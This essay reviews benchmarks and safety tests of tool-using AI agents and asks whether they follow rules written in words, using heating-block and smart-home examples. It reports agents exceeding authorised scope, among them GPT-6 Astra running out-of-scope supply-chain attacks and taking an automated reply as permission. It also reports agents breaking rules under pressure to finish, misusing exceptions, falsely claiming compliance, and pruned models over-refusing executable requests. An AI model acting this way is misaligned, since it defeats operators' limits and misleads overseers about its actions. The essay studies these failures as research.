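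The same models were asked to set a balcony light to 150%. The smallest wrote 150, the middle one wrote 120 with a syntax error, and the largest wrote 100. The official answer was a refusal, so all three were marked wrong. But many users would probably be happy with 100, especially if the agent told them it was the maximum. Similarly, in the lamp example, some people who ask for warm light would settle for dim light, and an agent can find out by asking. The error is to make the substitution without telling the user.

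Retrying can make things worse by replacing a mistake the simulator catches with one it can't. If the agent first calls `set_color_temperature` on the bedroom lamp, the simulator catches the mistake. The interactive prompt in *SMH-Bench* then tells the agent to correct the call and retry, but no corrected call can make this lamp's light warm. The nearest valid call changes the brightness, and the simulator would accept it even though it doesn't fulfill the request. A recovery rate that counted every accepted call after an error would record this as a success.

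### Refusing without refusing too much

Masood and colleagues' own system, Trail, tries to catch unwanted substitutes before there is a call. A model chooses a room, then a device in that room, then one of the device's operations. Each list comes from the home's actual devices, so the system can't invent any of them. Each list also includes the option "none". Trail multiplies the probabilities of the choices it made,

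$$c = p(\text{room}) \times p(\text{device}) \times p(\text{operation}),$$

and refuses if *c* is below 0.27.

For the bedroom lamp, suppose the model gives 0.98 to the bedroom, 0.95 to its light and, among the operations, 0.8 to "none" and 0.15 to `set_brightness` (these figures are invented). Then *c* is about 0.14 and Trail refuses. But Trail always follows the highest-scoring real option, even when "none", meaning that no operation fits, scores higher. With 0.6 for "none" and 0.4 for `set_brightness`, *c* is about 0.37, and Trail would go on to choose a brightness. The threshold came from validation requests. A higher one would prevent this but would also cause more refusals.

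Trail refused 88.5% of the requests that needed a hidden or unknown capability, while the fine-tuned model refused 24.5%. Trail scored slightly lower on ordinary requests, at 86.2% compared with the fine-tuned model's 89.7%.

A model that takes no action on nearly all impossible requests can also wrongly refuse most executable ones. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) removed parts of models to reduce the computing resources they need, then fine-tuned them on smart-home requests. The complete Qwen3-4B wrongly refused 7.7% of HomeBench's executable requests. After the researchers removed half of the model with one method, it took no action on 99.9% of the impossible requests, but it also refused 80.8% of the executable ones.

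## Restrictions written in words: what tests of tool-using models show

A lamp's description has no function for producing a colour the lamp can't make, and if a model invents one, a simulator can reject the call. Most state-dependent rules and prohibitions have no such check. The rule against running the heating block above 40 °C with the lid open is often just a sentence in the tool's `description`, and without a matching check it holds only when the model follows it.

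Suppose the log shows that an agent set 80 °C with the lid open. There are three likely explanations:

- The model missed the rule. Perhaps it never opened the manual, or the surrounding software dropped the sentence when it shortened a long conversation.
- The model misapplied the rule. It knew about the 40 °C limit but relied on an old reading that said the lid was closed.
- The model overrode the rule. It knew the limit and knew the lid was open, but heated anyway because the user wanted the samples by noon.

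Stating the rule more prominently helps a model that missed it, and a fresh sensor reading helps a model that misapplied it. Neither change does much when a model has both the rule and a current reading but still starts heating.

### Format rules in a parameter's description

*Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (Skripko, 2025) introduced IFEval-FC, a benchmark of 750 cases. Each case puts one format rule, such as a ban on punctuation, in the description of one parameter, and an ordinary program checks whether the model's call obeys it. GPT-5 wrote the user requests from versions of the functions without the rules, so the model under test had to put the value into the required format itself.

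Skripko tested eleven models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. None scored above 80% overall. Averaging the published scores for the 15 types of rule gives just under 80% for o4-mini, 78% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 67% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 22% for the weakest model, GigaChat 2. The averages hide very large differences between rules:

| Rule about the parameter's text | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.1, with reasoning |
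|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title format | 94% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Number of words | 82% | 78% | 94% | 96% |
| Number of commas | 56% | 82% | 52% | 78% |
| Frequency of a letter | 36% | 86% | 28% | 54% |
| Spacing pattern | 88% | 98% | 8% | 24% |
| Valid JSON | 58% | 0% | 68% | 68% |

All of these rules are in the schema's parameter descriptions. Opus 4.1 scored 100% on titles, so skipping those descriptions can't explain its 8% on spacing. Reasoning before the call helped it most with commas and letters, which suggests it had read those rules and miscounted. o4-mini's 0% on JSON looks like one misunderstanding repeated in every case. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from misapplying the rules, although the test can't prove this for any single call.

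The scores are a poor estimate of how often a model would break a device's limits. Skripko made the test deliberately hard by removing the types of rule that nearly every model followed and the functions for which models easily got all five requests right. A limit such as "between 4 and 95" is easier to follow than a rule that requires counting letters. Skripko also instructed models to call a function no matter what and never ask for clarification, because recent Anthropic models often asked, though asking may be the right response when the device is a heating block.

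### Policies, and success in every run

An operating policy can forbid a tool call that matches the tool's definition. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents whose system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained such a policy. In the simulated shop, another model plays the customer, and the agent has tools for cancelling and changing orders. Under the policy, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing anything, and it may help only one customer per conversation.

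The researchers ran each task four times and reported pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* repeated runs. (The similarly named pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the *k* runs succeeds, so it goes up as *k* grows, while pass^k goes down.) If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the chance that *k* runs drawn from those *n* were all successes is a ratio of binomial coefficients, and pass^k averages it over the tasks:

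$$\text{pass}^k = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{tasks}} \; \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A task with three successes in four runs contributes 75% to pass^1, 50% to pass^2 and nothing to pass^4.

GPT-4.1's pass^1 was 74% for the shop, 56% for an airline and 34% for a telephone company's technical support. Agents with the same pass^1 can differ greatly in reliability. If every task had a 74% chance of success in each run, pass^4 would be about 30% (0.74⁴), and a laboratory could infer little about the next run from one success. If the agent always completed the same 74% of tasks and always failed the rest, pass^4 would still be 74%, and the laboratory could try each task once and avoid those that failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass^1 was roughly 49% for both the airline and the telephone company, but its scores for the telephone company fell faster as *k* grew.

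A run can fail even if the agent broke no policy. The agent may have refused a legitimate request, or the simulated customer may have made an error that ruined the task, which happened in 12% of the shop conversations reviewed. A run can also pass despite a violation. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a shop run passes if the final database is correct and the customer has received the necessary information. An agent that cancels the right order without waiting for the "yes" would presumably pass, just as an agent that never checks the lid looks fine whenever the lid happens to be closed. *CCTU* (2026), a newer benchmark with limits on the number and order of tool calls, explicitly checks whether the agent followed such rules instead of inferring this from the outcome.

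### Where the rule is written

All the models in the τ²-bench paper date from 2025. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models on multi-turn coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. Some of this compliance was coincidental, because a model may do what a rule requires without having read it. The researchers withheld rules in separate runs to see what models did by default, and filled in the remaining labels by hand. The models followed 66.1% to 78.6% of the rules that oppose the defaults.

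A test of the lid rule needs the same control. If an agent has no reason to heat with the lid open, it will pass whether or not the rule is in its context.

Models failed to follow prohibitions and upper limits in 20.8% of cases, and rules that required something in 23.8%. These percentages are rough because a language model contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts, and when the researchers tried a different judge on a sample, it agreed with the original judge only 62% of the time.

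In a separate pilot with nine older models, Huang and colleagues put contradictory instructions in two places, recorded which one the agent followed, then swapped the instructions and repeated the test. The system prompt, the project's instruction files and the user's request tied for highest priority, with a mean rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78, followed by descriptions of reusable skills at 4.56. The pilot used only four pairs of instructions, none about devices, and the full order held in only six of the nine models.

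If the order holds for devices, the `description` of the heating block's tool is a weak place for the lid rule, because a user's "heat it to 80 now" would tend to override it. This low priority has a benefit, because outsiders write many tool descriptions, and a model that let any description outrank its user would be easier for a malicious server to control. MCP treats annotations only as hints for the same reason. However, a legitimate safety rule then gets the same low priority as an attacker's text. A laboratory can avoid this by copying the rules it trusts into the system prompt. Placement also affects how well models choose tools. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) found that small models chose tools more accurately when the definitions came as plain instructions instead of in the special tool format.

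In the largest experiment on where a rule is placed, agents did office work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has 97 scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. In one, a research grant payment needs two signatures, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The rule appeared either in an internal document that the task pointed to or in the user's request. Twelve open models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in the document and in 4.7% when it was in the request.

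The 32.2% is an average of two groups of models. Six broke the document's rule in 50 to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5 to 6.2%. All twelve followed the rule more often when it came from the user.

Where the rule appeared may not explain the whole gap. When it was in the document, the agent had to use the tools to work out that it covered this particular payment, whereas the user's request named the items the rule covered. For the heating block, the first case would be a general rule in the manual plus a lid reading from a tool, and the second would be a user who says "the lid is open, so stay below 40". Some of the document violations could therefore have happened because the agent misjudged whether the rule applied.

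### When the rule blocks the task

Lee and colleagues repeated every task that had a rule, this time adding pressure to finish. They instructed the agent not to stop until the work was done. Each time it stopped early, up to six times, the software sent it back to work with an automatic message marked as not coming from the user. Violations rose from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in the document and from 4.7% to 8.5% when it came from the user. About half of the runs that broke a rule only under pressure did so before any automatic message arrived, so the opening instructions alone were enough pressure in those runs.

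In 98.3% of the 1,016 document violations under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. A language model reviewed a sample of runs in which the agent broke the rule only under pressure. It found that in 87 of 98 document cases, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents usually cited the user's goal as their justification. In the grant scenario, Gemma 4 12B noted that an exception was meant for payments the bank had returned, then used it for a payment that was only missing a signature. The sample excludes tasks on which a model broke the rule both with and without pressure. Those tasks account for most of the document violations, and the reasons may be different there.

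Misusing an exception like this was the most common type of violation in the sample, occurring in 52 of 178 runs. Devices can have exceptions too, such as a maintenance mode or an `override` argument for technicians. A written rule about when to use one is itself a restriction in words, so leaving the exception out of the agent's tools would be safer.

Models can still miss rules in longer tasks. Software that runs agents often replaces old conversation with a summary, and *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests whether the summary keeps side conditions, such as a request to see every email before the agent sends it. The software in Unfinished-Bench always kept the first message, which contained the user's rule but not the document's, so only the document's rule could get lost. This loss might widen the gap in very long runs, but it doesn't explain the cases in which agents wrote the rule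 down first.

Agents can also break a rule through steps that are each permitted. In a test from *EAIR* (2026), several customer-service agents shared a cap of $40 per quarter on compensation, and each could approve up to $20 on its own. The total exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, more than one agent contributed through individually permitted payments. The agents had access to the cap but did not apply it to the next payment. Violations rose from 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure to 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference that could be due to chance. Since most runs broke the cap even under mild pressure, the agents seem more likely to have misapplied it than to have deliberately overridden it. Two agents that each dispense a permitted volume into the same well could make the same mistake, and a checker that keeps a running total would catch it.

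Like an instruction to finish, a performance target can lead a model to break rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested twelve models on tasks where such targets conflicted with ethical, legal and safety rules. It found violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8%, with most models at 25% or more. When asked later, models judged some of their own runs to be unethical. They could evidently recognise the violation then, but this doesn't prove that they were thinking of the rule when they broke it.

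### Authorised scope: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

The evidence on the most capable models comes mainly from security testing, where a client states which systems an agent may touch. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks whose goal lies outside the stated scope. Eight models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Checking only whether the agent reached the forbidden goal would have proved violations in at most 32.2% of any model's runs. Reviewing every action revealed another 331 violating runs. A device test that looks only at the final state can miss violations in the same way, because a block that overheated an hour ago may be back at room temperature.

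The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, in a simulation and published the results in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters that normally block such activity. When AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

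Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A device server that pauses a call for confirmation could also receive an automated answer.

OpenAI's own figures rank the two newer models in the opposite order from AISI's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes them as showing that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be right because the tests were different. Training may have fixed the behaviour in situations like OpenAI's test but not in those like AISI's. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does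 not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it after internal tests. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also didn't always report its actions accurately. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it scored below its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

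Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a trade-off behind the scope problem. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up before completing a task, and Jain said it was hard to balance this against staying within scope. Lee and colleagues produced the same trade-off in other models by changing only the instructions.

### How far security tests apply to devices

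The set-up in these tests is similar to that of an agent controlling devices. The agent has a goal, a limit stated in words, and tools that will carry out an action even if it is forbidden. But the percentages from these tests shouldn't be applied to laboratories or homes.

ScopeBench's tasks cannot be completed without breaking the rules. Caldwell and colleagues say their rates should be read as an upper limit for situations where the goal can also be reached by a permitted route. Most requests to a heating block can be met within the rules, but some can't. A protocol may call for 121 °C on a block that only reaches 95 °C, or an agent may need newer firmware that it isn't allowed to install.

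AISI also tests models under conditions it describes as deliberately permissive, which include open internet access and some disabled safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. An agent has many ways past a boundary on a computer network but almost none when it controls a heating block through three tools. An agent that also has a command line on the laboratory computer is closer to the network case. Astra may also have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of its results.

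Stated boundaries can also be vague. In an earlier AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the intended test area, but OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. A laboratory needs to state a rule before it counts something as a violation.

### Which cause each test can detect

To explain why a model broke a rule, testers need to know whether the model saw the rule, whether it understood that the rule applied, and whether following it would have had any downside for the model. Few tests record all three.

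| Test | Was the rule in the agent's context? | Did following it block the task? | What a violation indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval-FC, by Skripko | Yes | No | Missed or misapplied |
| τ²-bench, by Barres and colleagues | Yes | Sometimes | Unclear, because a failed run may not involve a violation |
| Conflict pilot by Huang and colleagues | Yes | No, but another instruction contradicted it | Which instruction took priority |
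| Compensation cap in *EAIR* | Yes | No, but there was pressure to pay | Probably misapplied |
| ScopeBench, by Caldwell and colleagues | Yes | Always | Probably overridden, though a model may have misread the boundary |
| Unfinished-Bench, by Lee and colleagues | Checked in each run | Always | Missed if the rule never appeared; the agent's notes help separate the other two |

A model can have a rule in its context without taking it into account, so the agent's written reasoning is very useful in Unfinished-Bench. Even with that reasoning, it can be hard to tell whether a model misapplied a rule or overrode it, as AISI's reading of Astra's transcripts shows. A model that takes an automated reply as permission has arguably misapplied the rule on authorisation. But if the model wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, it seems closer to having overridden the rule.

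Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. In the reviewed sample from Unfinished-Bench, Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have complied after 12 of its 20 violations.

### Training and clearer wording

One reply to these results is that the technology is unfinished, and that better training and clearer text will solve most of the problem. There is good evidence that models are improving. On IFEval-FC, the average across rule types rises from 51% for GPT-4o to 63% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for GPT-5. In ScopeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within scope 35.6 percentage points more often than Sonnet 4.6, even though it was also better at the underlying tasks. OpenAI says that in its evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

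But newer models aren't reliably better. AISI's rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed. Developers therefore still need to retest when a new model is more capable.

Clearer wording has had mixed results. When Barres and colleagues rewrote the telephone company's policy as step-by-step workflows, agents did slightly better in ordinary use but worse when they already had the correct sequence of actions, perhaps because the extra text confused them. In ScopeBench, writing the scope as a formal list of rules instead of a casual note made no significant difference. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI's rewrite, which suggests that ambiguity wasn't the only cause.

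Putting the rule in the user's request made a much bigger difference, cutting violations under pressure from 43.6% to 8.5%. A laboratory could do this easily by having its software add the relevant rule and the current lid reading to each request. But someone would have to choose the relevant rules, and software that can look up the lid reading and match it to the rule could also refuse the call.

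In Unfinished-Bench, GLM 5.3 had the lowest violation rate under pressure for rules in documents, with two violations in 194 tasks (1.0%). If that rate held for a laboratory's rules and the cases were independent, an agent that met 100 such conflicts would have a better than 60% chance of breaking a rule at least once.
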